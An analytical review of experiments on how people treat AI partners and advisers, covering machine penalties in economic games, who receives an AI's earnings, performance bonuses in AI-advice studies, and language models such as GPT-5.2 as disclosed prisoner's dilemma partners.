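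Only 4 percent of the players' answers were that the experimenter kept the money, compared with 21 percent among people who did not play. But the experimenter also keeps the money if nobody receives it. Combining the "experimenter" and "nobody" answers gives 46 percent for players and 40 percent for non-players, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing the game may have changed how people described unpaid money more than it changed whether they thought another participant would get it.

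An experimenter could test the self-serving explanation more directly by randomly assigning people to play or only read, asking all of them about the money before anyone makes a choice, and paying a bonus for correct answers.

### How much of the machine penalty is about money

Most experimenters who measure a machine penalty compare a human partner with a machine whose earnings they have not explained. In the data from von Schenk and colleagues, this gap has two parts, in percentage points:

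(human − no information) = (human − token player) + (token player − no information)

15.46 = 5.62 + 9.84.

Almost two thirds of the gap disappears when participants know that a person will get the machine's money. The remaining 5.62 points reflect a difference in how people treat a person and a machine that earns money for a person. This estimate is less certain because it comes from about 150 people per treatment, who each made 30 related choices.

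Estimates from false labels can have the same ambiguity. As von Schenk and colleagues point out, participants in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and co-authors were told nothing about the machine's payoffs, so the label may also have changed who participants thought got the money.

The two-thirds figure may not apply to other games. In a prisoner's dilemma or a negotiation, unlike in a dictator game, people also act on what they expect their partner to do. In Dvorak and co-authors' prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with ChatGPT even though a person always received the machine's earnings.

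Karpus and colleagues found something similar in a trust game. They told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to "the institution which the AI represents", and people still exploited the AI's cooperation. The researchers caution that benefiting an institution differs from benefiting a particular person.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested whether describing a machine as someone's representative helps. Groups of three people divided 12 points, and any two members could agree on a division that left out the third. The experimenters falsely labelled some players as AI. They told some groups that these players were autonomous agents, and told others that people might have delegated their decisions to an AI.

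In groups with both labels, supposed AI players earned about 18 percent less than supposed humans. The gap was 16.0 pence per round when the AI was autonomous and 14.8 pence when it represented a person. The estimated effect of representation was less than one penny, but the confidence interval includes a reduction of about eight pence, or half of the gap. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that representing a person removes the AI's penalty in bargaining, but it does not rule out a sizeable benefit.

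In their opening proposals, players offered supposed AI opponents fewer points. They may have cared less about the AI or the person it represented, or they may have expected an AI to accept less.

### Does a token player solve the problem?

When a token player receives the machine's earnings, the material consequences are the same for human and machine partners, because each point the participant gives up for the partner earns money for a person. The experimenter can describe this arrangement truthfully as long as the token player exists and receives the payment. This may be the right comparison for a study of an AI that works on someone's behalf.

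Paying the machine's earnings to a token player, a person behind the machine, is less suitable for measuring how kind people are to the machine itself. People shared in 24 percent of their choices when there was a token player but in only 9 percent when nobody was paid, so most of their kindness in the first case was probably meant for the person.

Token players also change what it means to reward or punish the partner. Rejecting an unfair offer from a person costs that person money, but rejecting one from a machine costs the token player money for a decision that someone else's program made.

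Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, provide evidence that it matters who receives the machine's earnings. At the University of Osaka, 78 people divided 100 points with another person or with the language model GPT-5.4. If a player rejected an offer, bargaining could continue, but the points lost value. In one treatment, part of the AI's earnings could go to another participant. They defined an unfair offer as one that gave the responder less than half.

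| Partner | Average opening offer by participants | Unfair opening offers that participants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 41.7 points | 85.3% |
| AI, earnings unpaid | 38.2 points | 86.0% |
| AI, earnings may go to a participant | 38.3 points | 97.6% |

Linking the AI's earnings to a person did not make participants' own offers more generous on average, but it made participants much less willing to reject the AI's offers. They accepted unfair offers from this AI more often than from people. An experimenter who looked only at acceptance could conclude that people are more forgiving towards machines, when participants may just have wanted to avoid costing an uninvolved person money.

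Another possible explanation is the wording of the instructions. To avoid hinting at the behaviour they expected, Fu and colleagues did not say outright that the AI's points could affect another participant's pay. They told participants only that their own pay might depend on the AI's earnings. Anyone who thought this AI was their own opponent had a selfish reason to accept an offer that favoured it. The sample was also small, with 26 people in each treatment making about five such decisions each.

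A simpler game, in which the responder can only accept or reject an offer, gives some support to the general pattern. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's experiment did not include a human partner whose points are worth nothing. An experimenter could add one by paying the partner a flat fee and telling participants so. This would help to separate the effect of playing with a machine from the effect of no one receiving the partner's earnings. If people shared as rarely with this partner as with an unpaid machine, the lack of a beneficiary would be enough to explain the low rate of sharing.

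### Why concealing the partner does not avoid the question

The issue remains when experimenters hide whether the partner is a person or a machine, because participants then have to guess both who makes the decisions and who gets the money. In one version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues told participants only that they were interacting with "intelligent machines or humans". Someone who suspected the partner was a machine could still wonder whether anybody received its earnings.

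Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the partner is human and, if it is a machine, a 20 percent chance that a person receives its earnings. The chance that a person benefits from the participant's generosity is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68 percent. If the partner's behaviour makes a machine seem more likely, that chance falls. The participant may become less generous for that reason alone, and the experimenter cannot separate this from a dislike of machines. Paying a token player without telling participants would not help, because their beliefs would stay the same.

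Experimenters can hide whether a partner is a person or a program and still tell participants who receives the partner's earnings. They could tell everyone that the money goes to another participant, the token player, who makes no decisions. To keep the conditions alike, they would have to give a human partner's earnings to a token player too, and pay the partner a flat fee. However, a human partner with no money at stake might play differently, and anyone who punished a partner would still be taking money from the token player.

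## Bonuses when an AI gives advice: three tests of performance pay

When an AI gives advice instead of playing a game, it has no earnings for the participant to care about. The participant sees a question and the AI's suggested answer, and decides whether to use that answer. Checking the answer takes more effort than accepting it, so researchers often pay for correct answers to encourage effort. They usually study over-reliance, which means following the AI when one's own judgement would have been better.

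Researchers studied how pay affects effort long before they studied AI advice. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied participants' pay. Most often, higher pay made no difference to average performance, though it tended to make results less variable. It helped mainly in tasks where more effort leads to better answers. Camerer and Hogarth compared this to production in a firm, with effort as labour and knowledge and skill as capital. A bonus can increase effort during a session without giving participants skills they lack.

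Three recent experiments tested performance bonuses for people who received AI advice, and their results seem to conflict. Bonuses made people rely on the AI less in one experiment and more in another, and did not reduce over-reliance in the third.

### A bonus for answering without the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that over-reliance can be a rational response to the way researchers pay. Suppose a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out an answer takes effort that the participant values at λ. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the participant with probability P(H), a participant who wants to maximise pay minus effort should accept the AI's answer when

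P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β).

With a reward of six pence, no penalty and effort worth one penny, the last term is 1/6. The participant should then accept the AI's answer even if their own would be up to about 17 percentage points more likely to be right. For example, if the AI has a 55 percent chance of being right and the participant has a 70 percent chance, accepting is worth 3.3 pence, while working out the answer is worth 3.2 pence after subtracting a penny for effort.

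Holstein and colleagues' solution is an extra bonus for correct answers that participants work out themselves. They tested it online with 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's answer and its level of confidence. Participants could accept that answer or choose to solve the image themselves, which opened a second screen without the AI's answer. Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more under one of three rules:

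- Baseline: six pence for every correct answer.
- Static bonus: three pence for every correct answer, plus three pence if the participant had chosen to solve the image.
- Dynamic bonus: three pence for every correct answer, plus six pence if the participant had chosen to solve the image and the AI's confidence was below 50 percent.

The table shows what a participant would earn on average from two images, with a 60 percent chance of solving either one correctly.

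| | AI 40% likely to be right: accept | AI 40% likely to be right: solve | AI 80% likely to be right: accept | AI 80% likely to be right: solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4p | 3.6p | 4.8p | 3.6p |
| Static bonus | 1.2p | 3.6p | 2.4p | 3.6p |
| Dynamic bonus | 1.2p | 5.4p | 2.4p | 1.8p |

Leaving effort aside, the baseline and the dynamic bonus both reward participants for using whichever source is more likely to be right. The static bonus makes solving more profitable even for the second image, where the AI is much more likely to be right.

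Participants could earn even more by choosing to solve an image and then entering the answer the AI had just given. With the static bonus, this would earn them an average of 4.8 pence on the second image, twice as much as accepting the same answer. Some participants wrote that they chose to solve images to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the AI.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
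|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance (share of AI answers accepted) | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The second row overstates copying, because someone who solves an image without help will also give the AI's answer whenever both are right. But solving an image this way was often wasted effort, since participants could have accepted the same answer with one click.

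The static bonus was also more generous than Holstein and colleagues intended. They wanted participants to earn the same whether they always solved the images themselves or always accepted the AI's answers, and they assumed solving an image would take 20 seconds. At that speed, a participant could solve 15 images in five minutes and earn 45 pence if half were correct. Accepting all 30 answers would also earn 45 pence if the AI was right half the time. But participants with the static bonus accepted few answers and still completed about 27 images, or one every 11 seconds. Solving 27 images and getting half right would earn 81 pence.

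The fall in reliance is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Holstein and colleagues' averages give the most weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted the AI's answers. The researchers also report reliance separately for three sets of ten images. Simple averages of those figures are 0.48 for the baseline, 0.21 for the static bonus and 0.33 for the dynamic bonus.

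The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus significantly improved accuracy and the static bonus significantly reduced it. However, their test statistics are about ten times larger than such small differences could produce with 60 people per group. The calculation may have counted the statistical weights as additional participants. A rough recalculation suggests that the dynamic bonus could have done anything from lowering accuracy by three percentage points to raising it by five.

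Participants with the dynamic bonus also worked more slowly. They gave about 15 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by the number of images completed), compared with 16 in the baseline and 17 with the static bonus. The most promising result comes from the ten images on which people tend to outperform the AI. Accuracy on these images was 57.3 percent with the dynamic bonus and 49.9 percent in the baseline, but a larger experiment is needed to establish that difference.

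### Paying for accuracy when the algorithm is better

In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues describe experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives, paradoxically, seemed to make people put unproductive effort into their own judgements when they would have done better to rely on an algorithm. In their own experiment, with almost 1,500 participants, they found the opposite.

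Participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About two-thirds of them then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Some received fixed pay, some were paid according to their own performance, and others competed in a tournament.

The experiment measured reliance as how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the algorithm's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first says €80, sees advice of €100 and settles on €90 has moved half the distance. With performance pay, participants moved about 14 percentage points further than with fixed pay on the first apartment, and about nine points further on later ones. The tournament had a smaller effect of about six or seven points after the first apartment. Both incentives also made people spend around five seconds longer on each apartment.

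Relying more on the algorithm made sense because it was far better at the task than the participants were. In a statistical model that predicted the true price from both estimates, an extra euro in the algorithm's estimate raised the prediction by about 85 cents, compared with about five cents for an extra euro in the participant's first estimate.

It is less clear that the incentives improved performance. The early summary reports that they did, both with and without advice, but Greiner and colleagues' 2024 working paper, *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (journal version in *Management Science*, 2026), reports only more effort and more reliance. In most comparisons, participants' final errors did not fall significantly. The extra time showed little sign of improving their first estimates, and those estimates varied so much that the effect of a modest increase in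 reliance was hard to detect in the final results. This fits Camerer and Hogarth's review, since pay increased effort in a task where effort alone achieved little.

Performance pay also changed how much the AI's description affected reliance on its advice. Greiner and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's advice also drew on human experts. On the first apartment, this description increased reliance by about nine percentage points among people with fixed pay, but had almost no effect among those with performance pay. A study that pays a flat fee may therefore overstate how much people would care about an AI's description if accuracy affected their earnings.

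### Paying for accuracy when people are better

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. Some raters had help from an AI fact-checker. The analysis of pay covers sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It judged only 60.5 percent of them correctly, while individual raters without assistance judged 67.3 percent correctly.

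All raters received an hourly rate. In the bonus version, their pay doubled if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 percent of them right. Unassisted raters scored 68.9 percent with the bonus and 67.3 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who saw the AI's web searches and quotations, but not its verdict, scored 72.4 percent with the bonus and 73.3 percent without it.

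Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing raters with and without the AI's help on sentences the AI had misjudged. On these sentences, the bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. The increase was barely statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons.

The bonus did not improve the accuracy of raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They were right about 42 percent of the time without the bonus and 40 percent with it (approximate percentages converted from Jain and colleagues' estimates). If anything, the harm from seeing a wrong verdict grew from about 19 to 27 percentage points, because the bonus helped only the raters who worked alone.

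The 80 percent threshold may have weakened the incentive. Suppose a rater is right 70 percent of the time and checks 14 sentences in an hour, about the average pace. If the bonus depended on that hour alone, the rater would have a 16 percent chance of earning it. An equally accurate rater who checked only six sentences would have a 42 percent chance, because a small sample is more likely to contain an unusually high share of correct answers. Working slowly could therefore raise a rater's chance of a bonus without improving accuracy, and raters did take longer over each sentence when they could earn the bonus. Paying for each correct answer would reward every improvement, but it could also encourage people to rush.

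### Why the bonuses had different effects

| Experiment | What earned the bonus | Better judge | Effect on reliance | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Correct answers after choosing to solve | Varied by image | Large fall | Unclear |
| Greiner and colleagues | Performance in estimating prices | The algorithm | Increase | Unclear |
| Jain and colleagues | At least 80% of ratings correct | People, on the sentences analysed | No reduction in over-reliance | Little or none |

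The results conflict largely because the bonuses rewarded different things. Holstein and colleagues paid participants extra for choosing "solve" over "accept", so the fall in acceptance is weak evidence of whether people trusted the AI less. Greiner and colleagues paid for good estimates however participants reached them, and the easiest way to improve an estimate was to move it towards the algorithm's.

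This does not fully explain the third result. Jain and colleagues also paid for accuracy, and their raters would have earned more by ignoring the AI when it was wrong. But they first had to recognise its mistakes, and the AI gave reasons and evidence for its wrong verdicts.

Practice seems to have helped more than money. In a later round, raters from the same pool, who had more experience by then, judged the low-confidence sentences without assistance and were right 74.1 percent of the time, up from 67.3 percent earlier. The bonus had added less than two percentage points. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out, but it is consistent with Camerer and Hogarth's comparison, because a bonus increases only effort, not the skill that practice builds.

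The three experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation. A single experiment could test it by paying everyone for correct answers and randomly assigning them an AI that is more or less accurate than they are. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI is could show whether pay changes reliance only when people know which source is better.

### Could participants have known the best decision?

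*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Thirty-nine concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only ten of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision.

Participants need to know how their answers will be scored and how the information they see relates to the truth. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should compare each choice with the best one available given that information, rather than with the outcome. For example, someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

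By this standard, some of what Jain and colleagues call over-reliance may have been reasonable given what the raters knew. They were warned that the AI could be wrong, but in the version with a bonus, they saw its reasoning and verdict without its confidence. They couldn't know that the AI was right about only 60 percent of the low-confidence sentences. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because over-reliance also occurred in a version that showed the AI's confidence but paid no bonus.

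Participants also need some idea of their own accuracy. The people in Holstein and colleagues' experiment could see the AI's confidence, but had only two practice images before they had to judge whether they could do better than it could.

Hullman and colleagues also say that researchers should generally use the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate their decisions. Under the static bonus, a participant who solved an image that the AI was 80 percent likely to get right could be maximising their pay, yet a researcher looking only at accuracy would count the decision as poor. Jain and colleagues' bonus had a milder form of the same problem, because they paid for passing a threshold but analysed average accuracy. A rater who was sure of passing, or sure of failing, had no financial reason to improve that average.

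### Choosing a bonus and reporting it

Researchers seldom explain how they decided what to pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on human–AI decision-making with crowdsourced participants. Of these, 83 reported base pay and 52 reported a bonus, but most gave no reason for the amounts. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results, and only five described how the researchers explained the pay to participants.

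Participants in one of those five studies were told that at least the top 50 percent, ranked by thoroughness, would receive a $2 bonus. Everyone received it. The statement was literally true, but it led participants to believe they had to compete.

Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers choose a payment scheme in five steps:

1. Decide what the payment is for, such as fair compensation, greater effort or more realistic stakes.
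2. Set the base pay, using the minimum wage, the platform's recommendations and a pilot study.
3. Decide whether to offer a bonus, how large it should be, what it rewards and how performance translates into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

They also provide a template for reporting the hourly base rate, the average, median and maximum bonus, and the rule for calculating bonuses. They do not say how large a bonus should be, and they have not tested whether studies that use their framework produce better data. Its more certain benefit is that readers could see when a bonus rewarded something other than what the researchers measured.

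Reporting the bonus relative to the fixed fee is useful, but it doesn't show how much participants gain by trying harder. Holstein and colleagues' participants earned an average bonus of 81 pence on top of their £1 fee. In the baseline, however, solving an image to raise the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 60 percent added only 1.2 pence on average. If that took 20 seconds, the extra effort earned £2.16 an hour. The fixed fee, which participants received however well they did, was worth about £5 an hour at the median completion time of 12 minutes.

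Researchers could strengthen the incentive by moving money from the fee to the bonus, but participants who find the task difficult would then earn less for the same time. Kaur and colleagues consider fair pay an ethical obligation, which limits how much money researchers should shift to the bonus.

A very small bonus can also lead to worse performance than no bonus. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students a fixed payment to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students offered nothing more got about 28 right, those who also earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23, and those who earned a full shekel got about 35. In a second experiment, teenagers collecting donations for charity raised more when they were unpaid than when they were paid a commission of 1 or 10 percent, even though the commission did not come out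 of the donations.

Gneezy's work raises a more basic objection, that performance pay can change the motives a researcher wants to study. People who would have worked hard for a cause they thought worthwhile may start to ask whether the money is worth the trouble. This matters for research on AI advice because people often check a machine's work out of professional pride or a sense of responsibility. Jain and colleagues tried to appeal to such motives by explaining to raters why catching an AI's false statements was important. A bonus might add to this motivation or partly replace it, and researchers can't tell which from average accuracy alone.

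Kaur and colleagues faced a similar problem when they applied their framework to an earlier study of reliance on AI in trip planning. Participants in that study had earned £0.20 for each correct answer. Kaur and colleagues considered a larger reward for being right when the AI was wrong, which would discourage participants from following it blindly. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI of their own accord, and the bonus would have paid them to rely on it in a particular way. Paying for overall accuracy avoids steering participants in this way, although they may still follow the AI too often.

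## A disclosed language model as partner: Anwar and Georgalos's 2026 laboratory experiment

Participants can negotiate with a language model when it is their partner in a game rather than an adviser. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play seven supergames of the prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and were told truthfully that their partner was a language model, while the others played against each other. In some sessions, participants could discuss the game with the model in their own words.

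The experimenters used a single dated snapshot of GPT-5.2 and reset it before every supergame. The model could use everything that had happened in the current supergame but nothing from earlier ones, and its instructions did not include the number of supergames. Participants therefore faced a new partner each time, as they would if matched with a different person. The supergames totaled 30 rounds in every session.

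Defecting on a cooperating partner gained 7 points, worth 56 pence if that supergame counted towards payment, or 8 pence on average given the one-in-seven chance that it did. Retaliation could cost more. If the partner copied the participant's previous move, a participant who defected once and then went back to cooperating would gain 7 points but lose 30 in the next round, which had an 80 percent chance of taking place. The expected loss was 17 points (0.8 × 30 − 7), or about 19 pence on average. Participants thus had only a small selfish reason to cooperate.

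### What a conversation changed

The table shows how often participants themselves cooperated.

| Partner and chat | Laboratory | All rounds | First rounds | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | Birmingham | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| AI, one chat before each supergame (180 seconds) | Lancaster | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round (120 seconds) | Lancaster | 85% | 89% | 83% |
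| Person, chat before every round (40 seconds) | Birmingham | 76% | 83% | 80% |

One conversation before each supergame raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points. Talking before every round added less than one point to that. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the true effect of the additional conversations could range from a six-point reduction to a seven-point increase.

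GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every supergame, so participants who could chat mainly learned from the conversation what to expect. Those who couldn't chat had to find out by playing. They cooperated in only 55 percent of rounds in the last three supergames, although they had already faced four partners that almost always opened with cooperation.

The sessions without chat took place in Birmingham and those with AI chat in Lancaster, so some of the 35-point difference may reflect differences between the two groups of students. However, participants in Birmingham who chatted with other people cooperated 76 percent of the time. Students there were evidently willing to cooperate under some conditions, so the change of laboratory is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

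### Own cooperation and joint cooperation

Anwar and Georgalos also report joint cooperation, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated. When partners could chat before every round, joint cooperation was 83.2 percent with the AI and 69.0 percent between people, a gap of 14.2 points. The gap in participants' own cooperation was smaller, at 8.4 points (84.7 percent against 76.3 percent).

Participants cooperated while their partner defected in 1.5 percent of rounds with the AI and 7.3 percent of rounds with a person (own cooperation minus joint cooperation). The larger gap in joint cooperation therefore partly reflects the AI's own choices. Joint cooperation is a useful measure of how well people and a model do together, but researchers studying how people treat a machine need to look at the people's choices alone.

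On that measure, the evidence of a difference is weak. Across all rounds, cooperation with the AI could be anywhere from about the same as with a person to 17 points higher. In the last three supergames, it was an estimated 3 points higher, with a range from 7 points lower to 13 points higher. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if participants were independent, but people who play each other influence one another.

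### Why the strategies are hard to tell apart

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies participants followed. When participants could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, and unconditional cooperation was the most common against the AI. This could mean people stopped guarding against defection when they played the AI, but the data are poorly suited to testing that.

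The estimation starts with a list of possible strategies and compares each participant's choices with what each strategy prescribes. If ε is the probability of an error, a strategy that gets n choices right and m wrong has a likelihood of

(1 − ε)ⁿ × εᵐ.

The method then finds the mix of strategies that best accounts for everyone's choices. Someone who plays tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation against a partner who never defects will cooperate in every round, so all three strategies have the same likelihood and the participant's choices cannot show which one they are using.

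The AI defected on a cooperating participant in 1.5 percent of rounds. Over 30 rounds, that is about one such defection for every two participants, compared with about two per participant when the partner was a person. Researchers can observe how a participant responds to a defection only if the supergame continues. Many people who appear to cooperate unconditionally with the AI may have been ready to retaliate but never had a reason to.

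The estimates also depend heavily on which supergames they include. In a March 2026 version of the paper, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators in repeated chat with the AI was 40 percent using all supergames and 12 percent using only the last three, although participants' actual cooperation rate hardly changed over the session.

Experimenters could separate the strategies by programming the partner to defect occasionally, or by asking participants what they would do after a defection. Programmed defections would change the partner's behaviour, though, and participants might stop trusting its chat messages.

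### What the comparison with people identifies

Anwar and Georgalos describe the last two rows of the table as a comparison that changes the partner but keeps communication fixed. Participants chatted before every round with both kinds of partner, but they had 120 seconds with the AI and 40 seconds with a person. In the March version, the researchers say they allowed more time for the AI because its replies could be slow. The extra time might also help participants reach an agreement.

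In the repeated chats, 80 percent of the time the AI stated a rule for how it would play, and 64 percent of the time it threatened to punish defection. People chatting with each other stated such a rule in only 3 percent of their contributions and never made a threat. Unlike people, the AI also rarely defected first.

Looking only at the first round does not solve this problem when players can chat, because the AI has already made its proposals and threats by then. The first-round cooperation rates, 89 percent with the AI and 83 percent with a person, therefore reflect both the partner's identity and what the partner said.

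The laboratory is another possible explanation, and the two versions of the paper suggest how much it can matter. The March version had no human pairs. For comparison, Anwar and Georgalos used data from Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment, in which people who could chat before every round cooperated 99 percent of the time in the last three supergames. The figure with the AI was 82 percent, and they concluded that people do not develop the trust in an AI that they develop in each other. They later added their own human pairs, who cooperated only 80 percent of the time in their last three supergames. In the new version, they conclude that people cooperate with the AI no less than with a person.

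The two groups of human pairs differ by about 19 points, which is more than the gap between human and AI partners in either version. Differences between Birmingham and Lancaster could therefore plausibly have produced the 8-point gap in the current comparison. Randomly assigning participants to human or AI partners within each laboratory would remove this uncertainty.

The experiment also has no treatment in which people play each other without chat, so it did not measure a machine penalty without communication. Anwar and Georgalos nonetheless write that the penalty "disappears" with communication. To show that chat removes it, they would have to compare human and AI partners, each with and without chat.

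Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment did include people who could not chat, and they cooperated 26 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent with the AI in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. But Dvorak and Fehrler added noise to their game, so that each action had a 10 percent chance of registering as the opposite one. With the noise, mutual cooperation earned an average of 27 points instead of 30 (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0), and a player needed to be 40 percent confident that the partner would reciprocate, instead of 27 percent. Theory predicts less cooperation under those conditions, whoever the partner is.

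Simulated participants would be a poor substitute for the missing human group. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared open-source models with human data. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed, but the models did not reproduce this drop. One model, Phi, came fairly close to the human average with a fixed partner but was far from it when partners changed.

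The article includes neither the instructions nor an explanation of what happened to the AI's points. Participants may have assumed that nobody received them, whereas cooperation with a person clearly benefited that person. If this mattered, it should have lowered cooperation with the AI, so it cannot explain why that cooperation was at least as high as cooperation with a person. Without this effect, though, cooperation with the AI might have been even higher. Paying the AI's points to a token player would have avoided this problem.

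### Other ways to use a language model as a partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an AI. They told 195 online participants that they would play either a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. For some participants, the researchers had the model predict the participant's next move before choosing its own. Participants played ten rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game.

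Since participants received the same description of both versions, any difference between the groups must come from how the model played. The version that made predictions coordinated better with participants, and participants more often took it for a person. Joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was also slightly higher with this version, but that measure includes the model's choices, and participants' scores in that game barely differed between the groups.

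No participant had a human partner, so the study could not test whether GPT-4 seemed as human as a real person. The instructions also suggested that the partner might be human, although the experimenters explained afterwards that this had not been possible. Participants knew there would be ten rounds, which gave them a reason to defect at the end. In separate tests, GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round. Participants received a bonus of one penny per point, so they gained only two pence by defecting on a cooperating partner.

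In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied what people expect a model to do. In their laboratory experiment, 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3. Someone who expects the others to choose low numbers should choose an even lower one, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero.

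Each student played once against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice fell from 29 to 23, and the share who chose zero rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could work out that answer, and four expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize.

Both models had chosen 50, so any student who expected them to choose zero was wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes had asked the models for their numbers about two months before the sessions and used the same answers for everyone. Any number below 50 would have won. For example, a student who chose zero would have brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Choosing 23 instead of 29 therefore made no difference to a student's earnings, but the lower choices are evidence of what students believed.

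Collecting the answers in advance ensured that everyone faced the same opponents and that the delay before a reply no longer mattered. This method works because the game has only one round; in a repeated game, the model has to respond to what the participant does.

The students always played against people before they played against the models, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had had more time to think. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the relevant game against people came first, the difference in average choices fell to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The instructions were also confusing, because they stated that the other players were participants from the same session and then asked students to "further suppose" that those players were language models. Some students may have treated the question as hypothetical,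 even though their answer could earn them real money.

### What free conversation adds and costs

Crandall and co-authors gave people and their algorithm the same list of messages. A language model makes such a list unnecessary because it can converse freely. Henning and Camerer (2026) point out in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* that free conversation can also make a hidden machine partner more convincing. They suggest using AI agents as "confederates", partners whose characteristics the experimenter controls.

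The experimenter has less control over what a language model partner says than over a fixed list of messages. Two participants in the same treatment can have quite different conversations, because the model responds to what each of them writes. Researchers must then classify thousands of messages to describe how the conversations differed, and the classification method can affect the results.

For the March version, Anwar and Georgalos used two language models to classify the messages. The models' classifications often differed under the preregistered categories, so the researchers had the models develop new ones. The October version instead uses a program with fixed rules, which gives the same result every time. In chats the researchers had set aside for testing, the program's label for the stated strategy matched the label two human coders had agreed on in 87 percent of cases. Before the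 coders discussed their disagreements, their own labels had matched in only 77 percent of cases.

One finding also changed. The March version concluded that people sent fewer emotional and social messages to the AI than to each other. In the October version, 19 percent of participants' contributions to repeated chats with the AI had emotional or social content, compared with 9 percent in chats between people. The human comparison group and the classification method also differed between versions, so either could explain the reversal.

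Researchers also need to track whether the participant or the AI sent each message. Anwar and Georgalos report that promises to cooperate were almost always kept, while threats to punish were carried out only about half the time. They connect this to research showing that people feel bound by their promises. But in the repeated chats, the AI made about 98 percent of the promises to cooperate if the partner cooperated, and about 97 percent of the threats, so the pattern mostly describes GPT-5.2 rather than the participants.

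The figure for threats may also be misleading. After a defection, the AI could propose a fresh start and threaten to punish the next defection. If it then cooperated, it would count as having failed to carry out its threat, even though it had done what it said.

### Keeping the same model

Language models can respond very differently to a partner's defection. In simulations by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never returned to cooperation after its partner had defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. In Anwar and Georgalos's March version, the strategy that best described GPT-5.2 was tit-for-tat, which returns to cooperation as soon as the partner cooperates again. The games were not identical, but participants who defected once and then cooperated could have lost GPT-4's cooperation for the rest of the game and regained GPT-5.2's.

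Models from different companies also behave differently. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* describes a tournament in which Anthropic's model was the most forgiving after a betrayal, followed by OpenAI's. The models also reacted differently to the stated chance that the game would continue. Researchers would therefore need to test several models, not just GPT-5.2, before drawing conclusions about language models in general.

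If experimenters specify only a product name, the company may replace the model behind it between sessions. Later participants would then have a different partner, and the experimenters might not notice. Specifying a dated snapshot of the model prevents this and lets researchers extend an experiment later. The March version of Anwar and Georgalos's paper covers only the two treatments with AI chat, and they could later report one without chat that used the same model.

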